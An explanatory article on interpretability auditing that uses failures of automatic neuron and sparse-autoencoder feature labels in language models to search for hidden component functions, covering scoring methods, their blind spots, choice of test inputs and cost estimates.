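# Using Mismatches Between Explanations and Behavior to Find Hidden Functions in AI Models

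## Component explanations and how they can disagree with behavior

Researchers who study the internals of AI models attach short explanations to individual parts, such as "this neuron responds to days of the week". Each explanation predicts when the part will be active and how it will affect the model's output. Anyone with access to the model's internals can test these predictions, which often fail. Some failures may come from functions or behaviors that nobody anticipated, so an auditor can use the failures to search for them. This practice draws on work on scoring explanations, detecting anomalies and auditing models, but it is not a single established method.

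Most of that work concerns large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts two ways of studying such a model. Behavioral methods treat it as a black box and compare inputs with outputs. They include red-teaming, the search for bad behavior by choosing inputs and reading outputs. Mechanistic interpretability examines the computation that turns inputs into outputs.

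### Components and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers revises these lists, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. A component is any part inside the model that researchers can measure separately. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a component or layer produces for a given input.

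Neurons and attention heads are components built into a model's architecture. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and outputs one number. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count a neuron as active when that number is positive. An attention head gives each token in the text so far a weight and carries information from the heavily weighted tokens to the current position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for experiments, has 144 attention heads. The larger GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons.

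Many components are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a neuron that Dreyer and colleagues found in an image classifier, which was highly active on pictures of lipstick and on pictures of wild boars. Attention heads can be polysemantic too. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that an inspection of every head in GPT-2 small found only 14 that might have a single role, and suggests that about 90% have at least two. One of them, head 10.2, copies digits from earlier in a text and also helps to complete web addresses. The researchers checked this by ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and measuring how the output changes. Removing head 10.2 harmed performance on both tasks more than removing any other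 head in its layer.

To get around this, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, worked with an SAE for one layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. An activation x at that layer is a list of 3,584 numbers, and the SAE has 16,384 features to describe it with. In the plain form that they set out, the SAE first computes

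f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f holds the strength of every feature on that input, and typically fewer than 1% of its entries differ from zero. The SAE then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Training pushes x̂ toward x while keeping f sparse. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature.

Features are usually easier to explain than neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, describes how researchers read through random samples of 50 neurons and 50 features and found that the neurons were typically active in several unrelated contexts. But a feature belongs to the SAE and only approximates what the model does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that with an SAE of 16 million features inserted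 into GPT-4, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Despite this limitation, features count as components too, because researchers measure and label them just as they do neurons.

### How researchers write explanations

In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for 307,200 neurons, too many for people to read through by hand, and much later work uses the same method. Researchers run the model they are studying over a large body of text and record where a given component is most active. They then give those excerpts to a language model, which summarizes what they have in common. If the excerpts all come from contracts, the label might be "legal clauses".

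The results were poor at first. OpenAI scored each label by having GPT-4 guess the neuron's activations from the label alone, and just over 1,000 labels reached 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. Better labeling models have helped since, but the method has inherent limits. If the excerpts show only a component's strongest activations, the label is not a reliable description of the weaker ones. The label also depends on which texts the researchers used. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which people interpreted the same directions in the model's activations very differently depending on which dataset the examples came from. And the labeling model usually gets no information about how the component affects the output.

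### Three kinds of mismatch

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, treat the description of a feature as a hypothesis about its behavior. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron labeled as representing the color blue. For the label to be right, the neuron must activate strongly wherever the word "blue" appears and stay close to zero elsewhere, and raising or lowering its activation by hand must move the model's output toward or away from blue things. A label can meet some of these conditions and fail others.

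Suppose a language model contains a neuron labeled "days of the week". The labeling model generated this label from excerpts such as "the meeting is on Tuesday" and "we open again on Monday".

An unpredicted activation occurs when the component is active on an input that doesn't fit its explanation. The invented neuron is strongly active on "our office hours are nine to five", which mentions no day. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found a real case in Meta's open model Llama 3.1, where a feature labeled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". They suspect that the feature tracks the letters "coff" and has little to do with the drink.

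A missing activation occurs when a component is inactive on an input that fits its explanation. The invented neuron, for example, stays at zero on "Saturday" and "Sunday". Ronge and colleagues found an example in a feature whose label mentioned drinks, "particularly wine and coffee". The feature was inactive on the word "coffee" alone and was active only when a phrase such as "cup of" came first. It was also active on "cup of poison", which doesn't fit the label.

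A component can also affect the output in ways its label does not suggest. Researchers look for such effects by ablation or by steering, which means adding or amplifying a direction in the activations and measuring how the output changes. Amplifying the invented neuron produces phrases that put a request off, such as "we will get back to you", rather than the names of days. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a real feature that is active mainly on sentences about business competition and pushes the output toward war. The two topics are related, since English has trade wars and bidding wars, but a label written from the inputs alone would be only "competition". OpenAI raised the same worry about a neuron that is active on periods. It could be signaling that the next word needs a capital letter or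 keeping count of sentences, and "periods" would describe the inputs in either case.

When a prediction fails, the explanation may be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, and an improved labeling model traced the trigger to the word "Hates" in film titles.

A mismatch may also come from the measuring tool. One of the experts who tested DECODE found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The missing activation on "state" reflects how the SAE happened to divide up the words and is not evidence of anything odd in Gemma.

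The remaining possibility is that the component has a function nobody described. Someone who had labeled head 10.2 "copies digits" could have tested it on many strings of digits without learning about the web addresses.

These causes are hard to distinguish using only one failure. Ronge and colleagues had a feature labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" that responded just as readily to photographic exposure. They could not say whether the feature combined several concepts, the automatic label was wrong or the steering had failed. The invented neuron is a mixed case because a better label, "working days and office hours", would explain the unpredicted activation and the lack of activation for the weekend, but not the postponed requests.

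### Hidden functions and hidden behaviors

A hidden function is something a component does that its accepted explanation leaves out, while a hidden behavior is something the whole model does that its developers or auditors did not know about. The invented neuron has a hidden function because it pushes replies toward postponement. A customer-service assistant would have a hidden behavior if it put off urgent complaints whenever the customer mentioned a weekday. Someone would have to observe the assistant doing this to establish the behavior, since the neuron alone is not enough evidence.

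One reason is that steering experiments can push a component well beyond its normal range. Ronge and colleagues cite a demonstration from *Scaling Monosemanticity* in which researchers set a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum activation, and the model then included a bridge in its directions to a nearby grocery store. An effect at that setting is weak evidence of what the feature does at normal activation levels.

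Other components can also mask what one component does. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) reported that researchers had found models with many independent clusters of components doing exactly the same thing. Lamsiyah and colleagues write that when a model has redundant pathways, ablating a feature it really uses may change nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes backup components that look unimportant until researchers remove the group of components that normally does the job. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes the idea that a model repairs itself after damage, arguing that the opposition between the components is already present in the intact model. On either account, a component can have a function that an auditor cannot see in the model's ordinary output.

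Sometimes the function does affect the output, but the resulting behavior is unsurprising. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the "coffee" feature and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, it stopped writing "coffin" and used words like "casket". The label had left out a real effect, but in that sentence the feature was only helping the model write "coffin" where the word was appropriate.

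A model with no known hidden functions could still have a hidden behavior, because a behavior can depend on many components acting together, even when each component has a good explanation.

### Defects and leads

Most researchers treat a mismatch as a defect to score or repair, which is sensible if the goal is an accurate label. OpenAI asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to its own labels, then used the neurons' activations to revise the labels, which raised the scores. Gur-Arieh and colleagues noticed that labels based on a component's inputs miss its effects on the output, and proposed better ways of writing labels. Sharkey and colleagues argue that when a hypothesis fails, researchers must improve either the hypothesis or the way they divided the model into components.

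DECODE shows the habit most clearly. It sorts features into five categories: one for good explanations, two for faults of the SAE and two for patterns that the labeling model overlooked. It proposes retraining the SAE, rewriting the explanation or filtering out the noise. An overlooked pattern could well be a hidden function, but DECODE treats it as a reason to improve the prompt. Kim and colleagues concede that polysemantic features, and features best understood through their effect on the output, may deserve a category separate from noise.

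A lead is a recurring mismatch that is worth investigating and whose cause is not yet known. Using mismatches as leads is a further step, and a decent argument for it is that repairing an explanation can discard information. Someone who relabels the hypothetical neuron "working days and office hours" will see the activation score rise and may never ask about the postponed requests.

The argument against using mismatches as leads is that there are thousands of them and most may be uninformative. Three experts used DECODE to sort all 16,384 features of that one Gemma layer, and they judged between 45% and 51% of them well explained, leaving roughly 8,000 to 9,100 that were not. These totals are rough because each expert assigned final categories to only about a hundred features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest, not very accurately. Still, all three attributed most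 of the failures to noisy features with no coherent pattern. If they are right, an auditor who followed up every mismatch would spend most of the time studying the defects of an SAE. Anyone who proposes mismatches as leads therefore has to show that auditors can pick out the good ones, and that what these reveal is useful enough to justify the search.

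## Turning an explanation into predictions that can fail

An auditor can find mismatches only if the explanation is specific enough to be wrong, and many labels aren't. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) quotes the GPT-4 label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves open whether the neuron should also be active on question marks. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to". An auditor testing the label "mentions of pizza and related food items" has to decide whether lasagna counts as related before treating the neuron's inactivity on "lasagna" as an error.

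Huang and colleagues treat an explanation as a set of texts. The neuron should be active on every text in the set and inactive on all others. Because the set is infinite, a tester has to sample texts from inside and outside it. For "years between 2000 and 2003", the sample might be the four years, plus "pizza" and "$5.75" from outside the set. Scoring methods differ mainly in how they choose the sample and how they count disagreements, and both choices affect which mismatches can show up.

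### Simulating a neuron from its label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, devised the procedure behind OpenAI's scores. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, describe the steps. GPT-4 wrote each label from the 20 texts, out of 50,000, that activated the neuron most strongly. It then acted as a simulator, using the label to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of a test text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations:

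r = Σ(a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √[Σ(a_t − ā)² × Σ(s_t − s̄)²]

Here a_t is the real activation on token t, s_t is the simulated one, a bar marks an average, and the sums run over all tokens in all the test texts. The score is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Either kind of mismatch lowers r only if it occurs in the test texts. Bills and colleagues used ten texts per neuron, five with its strongest activations and five chosen at random. An unpredicted activation will appear in the top five if it is among the neuron's strongest. A weaker one has to appear in the five random texts, and a missing activation usually does too. EleutherAI, a research group, pointed out in 2024 that this favors broad labels. In its example, a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given the label "the word stop" would predict activity on every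 "stop" and could still score well.

A positive score doesn't guarantee that the label contributed anything. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) re-examined 400 of these neurons. A rule that predicts activity throughout the five top texts, without using the label, scored 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, which inflates its score somewhat. Still, a simulator can get a good part of the correlation by distinguishing the top texts from the random ones, without identifying which tokens are active.

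Bills and colleagues also proposed a score based on the model's output. They put the simulated activations into GPT-2 XL in place of the real ones and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They compared this with the change from fixing the neuron at its average activation:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activation)

A score of 1 means the substitution made no difference. Calculating this score takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. The ablation score still tests only whether the label predicts when the neuron is active, though it gives more weight to activations that matter to the output. The invented "days of the week" neuron could get a perfect ablation score and still push replies toward postponement, because correctly simulated activations would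 reproduce that effect too.

### Cheaper yes-or-no tests

A simulator has to produce a number for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) asked for yes-or-no answers instead. They reasoned that an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so predicting whether it is active at all matters most. They estimated that scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each, using a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, would cost $588 with a test called detection, $676 with one called fuzzing and about $3,600 with the cheapest form of simulation.

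In detection, a judge model reads the label and five texts, then picks the texts on which the feature should be active. For their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues gave the judge 100 active texts per feature, ten from each tenth of the feature's activations, and 100 random inactive ones. If the judge applies the label correctly, an active text it doesn't pick indicates an activation the label failed to predict, and an inactive text it picks indicates a predicted activation that didn't occur.

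Testing a label on weaker activations can reveal errors. For one feature of Gemma 2 9B, the labeling model was shown the strongest activations and wrote a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Over its full range, the feature was also active on "buff" and "Buffy", and the label's detection accuracy was 0.74. A second label, based on a random sample of active texts, included those words and reached 0.93. A test that used only the strongest activations would have given no reason to doubt the first label.

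Detection is much worse at revealing missing activations. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so a random inactive text usually has nothing to do with the label, and the judge easily rejects it. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random inactive texts cannot show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in certain contexts. To find out, the tester has to add inactive texts that closely resemble the active ones.

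In fuzzing, the tester marks some tokens in each text, and the judge says whether they fit the label. This can catch a label that describes the right texts but the wrong words in them. Fuzzing and detection sometimes disagree sharply. One feature's label, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The judge recognized "is" as the right sort of word when it was marked, but many texts contain linking verbs, and the label did not specify which of those texts would activate the feature. A gap like this suggests that the label leaves out some condition on the context.

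Fuzzing has its own problem, which Chen found in stored test results on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with their labels and scores. Most of the active examples are 17-token excerpts centered on the strongest activation, which is therefore the ninth token. For 500 features of GPT-2 small, a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on active and inactive examples) of 0.979. The judge models, which read the labels, reached 0.838. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code, and under a more cautious reconstruction the rule scored 0.880. In the few cases where the rule was wrong, the judges rarely gave the same answer, so their scores may well be valid. But the score alone can't show whether a judge used the shortcut, and Chen recommends reporting it beside the best score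 a rule can get without the explanation.

Paulo and colleagues designed a further test, intervention scoring, for effects on the output. They steer with the feature while the model writes, and then check whether the resulting text makes the explanation more probable to a judge model:

S = average of [log p(explanation | text written with steering) − log p(explanation | ordinary text)]

Intervention scoring compares only interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough push can force the model into monotonous output that is trivially easy to describe. One feature made the model produce words associated with reputation, though no simple description fitted the texts that activated it. Across the tested features, fuzzing and intervention scores were slightly negatively correlated, so some features with poor labels may be easier to describe by their effect on the output. Intervention scoring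 does not detect activations that the explanation failed to predict, or predicted activations that did not occur.

### Precision and recall

Huang and colleagues asked whether a high simulation score means that a label is accurate. They randomly sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons from the roughly 0.6% whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and wrote a sentence around each one. The researchers also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fit the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% to be valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

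They then calculated two proportions:

precision = (texts that fit the label and activate the neuron) / (texts that fit the label)

recall = (texts that fit the label and activate the neuron) / (texts that activate the neuron)

1 − precision is the share of texts fitting the explanation that cause no activation. 1 − recall is the share of activating texts that don't fit the explanation. The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

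Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. Even for these top-scoring labels, then, an average of 36% of the texts that fit a label did not activate its neuron, and half of the texts that activated a neuron did not fit its label. The mean F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for labels assigned at random. Across the 300 neurons, F1 correlated at about −0.1 with the original simulation score, so a higher score did not indicate a better label.

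One neuron was labeled "days of the week". It was active on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about groceries. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron labeled "color-related words" was inactive on "magenta" but active in a sentence about someone opening a bakery.

Two features of the study make these numbers look worse. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so the unpredicted ones include faint activations that a label based on the top 20 texts was unlikely to cover. And every label in the sample had already scored at least 0.8, so that score varied too little to correlate strongly with F1. Neither feature explains why a days-of-the-week neuron is inactive on "Thursday".

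Papers use the words "precision" and "recall" in opposite senses. Huang and colleagues treat the explanation as a prediction about the neuron. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, treats the feature as a detector of the concept. This swaps the two kinds of error:

| Mismatch | Explanation predicts the component (Huang and colleagues) | Component detects the concept (*SynthSAEBench*) |
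|---|---|---|
| Missing activation | False positive; lowers precision | False negative; lowers recall |
| Unpredicted activation | False negative; lowers recall | False positive; lowers precision |

From here on, "precision" and "recall" have the meanings that Huang and colleagues give them.

The same researchers tested whether the labeled neurons affect the output as their labels suggest. Suppose a neuron is labeled as representing years. When the model reads "The year after 2023 is", a tester can replace the neuron's activation with the one it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the label is right, the model should answer 2001. Huang and colleagues built tasks of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, covering about 80,000 of OpenAI's labels in total. They ranked neurons by how well the relevant label had scored, swapped the activations of the top few percent, and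 repeated this with larger and larger groups.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had no more effect than neurons chosen at random, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the concept had a far larger effect, so the model did use some of its neurons for these tasks, but the labels were poor at identifying them. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. If even an accurately labeled neuron can fail this test when swapped alone, failing it is weak evidence that a neuron has a hidden function.

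### How a high score can hide a failure

Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "2000 and 2001". This label is half wrong but can still get a perfect simulation score, because the test uses only the five texts that activate the neuron most, which contain "2000", and five random ones. If none of these texts contains "2001", the error does not affect the score.

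Let n be the share of all texts that contain "2001". The probability that at least one of the five random texts contains it is

1 − (1 − n)^5.

If n is 0.1%, this is 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5%, so the test would miss the error roughly 199 times out of 200, assuming none of the top texts mentions both years. A tester would need 693 random texts to have an even chance of including at least one "2001". A tester who instead writes texts to fit the label will use "2001" in about half of them and find a precision of 0.5.

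The same arithmetic applies to activations that the label doesn't predict. If a neuron labeled "2000" is also weakly active on another word that appears in 0.1% of texts, five random texts will include that word only 0.5% of the time. But here a tester can't find the error by writing texts to fit the label, because the other word is unrelated to the label. A tester can find such errors without knowing what to look for by searching a large body of text for activations, as Huang and colleagues did.

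### Labels that are too generic or too specific

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes two ways a label can fail. In its hypothetical example, a neuron in an image model is active on pets. The label "animal" is too generic because it also fits bears and flamingos, on which the neuron is inactive. The label "dog" is too specific because the neuron is also active on cats. So if a label is too generic, some predicted activations will be missing, and if it is too specific, some activations will be unpredicted. A label that covers only one of a polysemantic component's triggers is too specific.

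To find out which scores detect these failures, the researchers started with a correct label and corrupted it. In the Missing Labels Test, they removed the label from a random half of the inputs that had it. In the Extra Labels Test, they added it to random inputs until twice as many had it. A usable score should fall in both tests. The researchers required a noticeable fall for more than 90% of neurons, and ran the tests on real vision and language models and on idealized neurons.

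Most of the 18 scores failed at least one test, mainly because components are so rarely active. Suppose that a component is active on 100 out of 100,000 texts. A generic label fits those 100 and another 100. A specific label fits only 50 of them. The scores come out as follows, where 1 is perfect:

| Score | Too generic | Too specific |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9990 | 0.9995 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
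| Precision | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy is nearly perfect for both bad labels because almost every text neither fits the label nor activates the component. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) warns against accuracy for the same reason and uses F1 instead. When a label predicts activations that don't occur, recall doesn't change and balanced accuracy barely drops. Precision doesn't account for activations the label failed to predict. F1 and correlation passed both tests, as did cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union, which is the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the component divided by the number that do at least one.

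Correlation passed only when the researchers calculated it on an ordinary sample of inputs. When they chose half of the inputs from those that activated the neuron most strongly, as Bills and colleagues had, it detected the extra labels for only about 60% of real neurons. In a separate experiment with neurons whose function they already knew, Oikarinen and colleagues checked how reliably each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation on an ordinary sample had the highest average of all the scores, 0.88 out of 1. With the sample weighted toward strong activations, its average dropped to 0.66.

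Popular methods often measure only recall or only precision. Showing people a neuron's strongest activations and asking whether the label fits measures recall, so it can't expose a label that is too generic. EleutherAI measured precision by asking a model to write ten texts that fit a label and counting how many activated the feature. This exposed many labels whose texts failed to activate the feature, but it can't reveal a second trigger that the label omits. An auditor looking for hidden functions needs recall at least as much as precision, and the sample has to include weak activations.

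### Keeping the individual errors

In the table above, F1 is 0.67 for both bad labels. F1 is fine for comparing labels, but an auditor can't tell from it whether the component is inactive where it should be active or active where it should be inactive. It also doesn't distinguish "Thursday" from the Declaration of Independence. Inactivity on "Thursday" may only mean that the label is a little too broad, whereas activity in a sentence about Philadelphia raises the question of what else the neuron does.

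Scores for individual components are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features of two language models repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. When they drew a new random set of active texts from the same source, the ten features with the best simulation scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance, and the same was true of detection scores. Average scores stayed fairly steady, which hid the problem. An auditor who sorted components by score and inspected the worst would probably get a different list on every run. A single mismatch is easier to check, because anyone can rerun the model on the same text and see whether the component is active.

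Components with good scores are also worth checking. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found more than 100 features labeled "plural nouns" in one collection. Detection can give all of them high scores because it doesn't test whether a label distinguishes one feature from another. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat successful prediction on unseen texts as only moderate evidence for a description. Their strongest rating requires that the description also hold up against counterexamples and separate the feature from similar ones. Identical labels give identical predictions, so any difference in when the features are active must appear among the errors. A high-scoring label with a small, consistent group of unpredicted activations may be a better lead than a label that fails everywhere, which could just belong to a noisy feature.

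Keeping the errors takes little extra work, because the usual tests already produce them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a typical test. For each feature, one model writes a description and another uses it to judge up to 50 each of active texts, random inactive texts and harder inactive texts. The published result is the average over 100 features of the AUROC, which is the probability that the judge rates a random active text above a random inactive one. Each average summarizes up to 15,000 separate judgments. The wrong judgments are the useful output for someone looking for leads, if each is listed with its text, the active token, the activation strength and the judge's answer. The strength helps distinguish faint activations from substantial ones, and the answer lets a person check whether the component departed from the label or the judge misapplied it.

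## Choosing inputs on which the explanation may fail

The worst texts for testing an explanation are the ones the labeling model used to write it. All of them activated the component, so they can't reveal cases where the explanation predicts an activation that doesn't happen. The labeling model also wrote the explanation to cover them, so they will reveal few activations that the explanation doesn't predict. If the labeling model wrote the label for the invented "days of the week" neuron from 20 sentences about Mondays and Tuesdays, those sentences will fit the label.

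Testing a label on new texts helps only a little if they are the same kind as the excerpts used to write it. EleutherAI found that labels written from the full range of activations scored better than labels written from only the top activations, and attributed this to the test texts also covering the full range. An auditor needs texts that differ from the original excerpts in ways that might make the label fail.

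### Weaker activations

The easiest new texts to obtain are those that activate the component less strongly. A search for the component's strongest activations also records the weaker ones, so the only extra work is having a judge read the texts.

Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, checked automatic labels for the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and found 19 inadequate. Seven of the 19 were too broad or too narrow, which they attributed partly to the labeling model seeing only the strongest activations. Weaker activations made up more than 98% of the total.

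Sampling the full range can still miss a less common trigger. The automatic label for one feature, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. A human expert tested the feature by hand and wrote a longer label that also covered "thus far" and "to date", but the longer label scored only 59%. If the expert was right, the short label omits two triggers and still scored high, presumably because most of the active texts contained "so far".

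Weak activations are also noisy. For one feature studied by Paulo and colleagues, the strongest activations led to a clear label about food and leftovers, with a detection accuracy of 0.89. A random sample of texts that activate the feature led to a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. Weak activations revealed "Buffy" for the "buffer" feature, but here they only obscured the pattern. An auditor has to read them to find out whether they are informative. Even then, they can reveal only activations that the explanation fails to predict, because every text in the sample activates the feature.

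### Close negatives

An auditor looking for missing activations needs texts that fit the label but leave the component inactive. These are easiest to find among close negatives, which are inactive texts that resemble the active ones. The invented neuron is inactive on weekend days, so "the shop closes early on Saturday" is a close negative for it.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) tested explanations on sentences that resembled activating ones but did not activate the feature. These sentences were better than randomly chosen inactive ones at proving explanations wrong. They also exposed biases in existing methods, whose explanations tended to be too broad. According to *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, the main bias is toward recall, which random inactive texts do little to correct.

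Ma and colleagues also objected that a single description does not account for polysemantic features. They wrote explanations in several parts and refined them through a branching series of revisions, and both changes improved the explanations. An auditor can use the multi-part format to test each proposed trigger separately.

An auditor can find close negatives with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The auditor embeds the whole collection and picks the inactive texts nearest to the active ones. Embedding 300,000 short texts would cost about $1.50 at the price Paulo and colleagues estimated, and the same embeddings work for every component.

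Similar features are another source of test inputs. *Descriptive Collision* proposes comparing a feature with its eight nearest neighbors, the features most often active on the same texts. For each neighbor, a judge reads four pairs of texts. In each pair, one text activates the feature under test but not the neighbor, and the other activates the neighbor but not the feature. If the label fits both texts equally well, the judge can only guess which one activates the feature. The paper estimates that this costs roughly 32 times as much as a single detection score, or about 19 cents per feature at the price Paulo and colleagues gave for detection.

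Close negatives won't reveal a second, unrelated trigger. If the invented neuron also responded to tax forms, searching for texts about weekdays that don't activate it wouldn't uncover this.

### Text written for the test

An auditor can also ask a language model to write texts that fit the label. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature whose published label was about web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, but texts written to fit a narrower label, about the programming language Dart and particular objects in its code, activated it strongly. The first label was close to the right topic, so testing it on random inactive texts would probably not have exposed the problem.

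Generated texts test a label only on the kinds of cases that the model writing them produces. For the "stop" feature that EleutherAI described, a model might write many sentences with "don't" and none with "won't". A correct label may also fail the test because the model wrote poor examples. When labels failed EleutherAI's test with generated texts, EleutherAI could not tell how many of the labels were wrong and how many of the texts were poor examples.

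It helps to give the writer more than one task. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, that could write four kinds of test:

- texts that should activate the feature;
- texts that should not;
- matched pairs that differ only in the supposed trigger;
- texts designed to break the current explanation.

One feature seemed to respond to "video". The agent wrote sentences about music videos, but these did not activate the feature, so it concluded that the feature responded to recorded evidence instead. EleutherAI warned in 2024 that models were bad at writing texts that almost contain a concept, but a more recent model succeeded here.

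The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so testing all of that SAE's roughly 16,000 features would cost about $6,000 to $28,000. Its final labels scored slightly below the ordinary automatic ones, averaging 81.6% against 83.8% across 27 features. In one run it tried 45 rewordings of a label to gain two percentage points, without testing anything new. An auditor would learn more from the agent's failed predictions than from its final labels.

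Generated texts can also help show whether a feature responds to a word or to a topic, for example by adding the word to unrelated text or rewording a text to remove it. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) emphasizes this distinction for features that seem to track reasoning. But a feature's failure to respond to a well-written text is not necessarily meaningful. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) for the finding that most interpretable features don't respond reliably to texts like the ones that activate them.

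### Text from another collection

A label that fits a neuron's behavior on one dataset may not fit it on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 on one dataset suggested that it encoded song titles, or perhaps their grammatical structure. When the researchers ran the model on 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. The researchers recommend testing every hypothesis of this kind on several datasets.

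Some features never activate on a poorly chosen collection of text. Paulo and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of RedPajama, a large collection of web text, and found that in an average layer, 15% of the roughly 131,000 features never activated. With text from the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1%. Using passages of 1,024 tokens instead of 256 also reduced the share of inactive features, from 15% to 5%.

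Switching to source code, another language or long conversations may reveal triggers that an ordinary web sample doesn't contain. Each new collection requires another run of the model, and the judge has to read the results. Many of the mismatches will be uninteresting. For example, a label written from English news is likely to fail on computer code simply because whoever wrote it wasn't considering code.

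### Random text and rare functions

Random text is the least efficient source of mismatches, but it is the only one that directly shows how common they are in ordinary use. Suppose that a type of input makes up a share p of all texts. As in the "2001" example, the probability that n random texts include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

To make this 95%, the auditor needs (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

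n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For an input type that occurs once in 100,000 texts, that means about 300,000 texts. The 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used make about 39,000 texts of 256 tokens, enough for only a 32% chance of including such an input.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because the component must also respond to the input and the judge must notice the mismatch. If the component is active on half the inputs of this type and the judge catches 80% of the mismatches, the effective frequency is 0.4p and the auditor needs 7.5/p texts, or 750,000.

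Having a judge read 300,000 short texts costs about $18 at the price Paulo and colleagues gave for detection. That is affordable for one component, but doing it for all 16,384 features of a small SAE would cost about $289,000.

Running the model shows which texts activate the component, and the judge only has to read those, since an unpredicted activation can't occur in any others. If the component is active on one text in 1,000, then 300,000 texts yield about 300 active ones. A trigger that occurs once in 100,000 texts should account for about three of them. Reading 300 texts per feature reduces the cost for the whole SAE to about $290, plus one run of the model, which records every feature at once.

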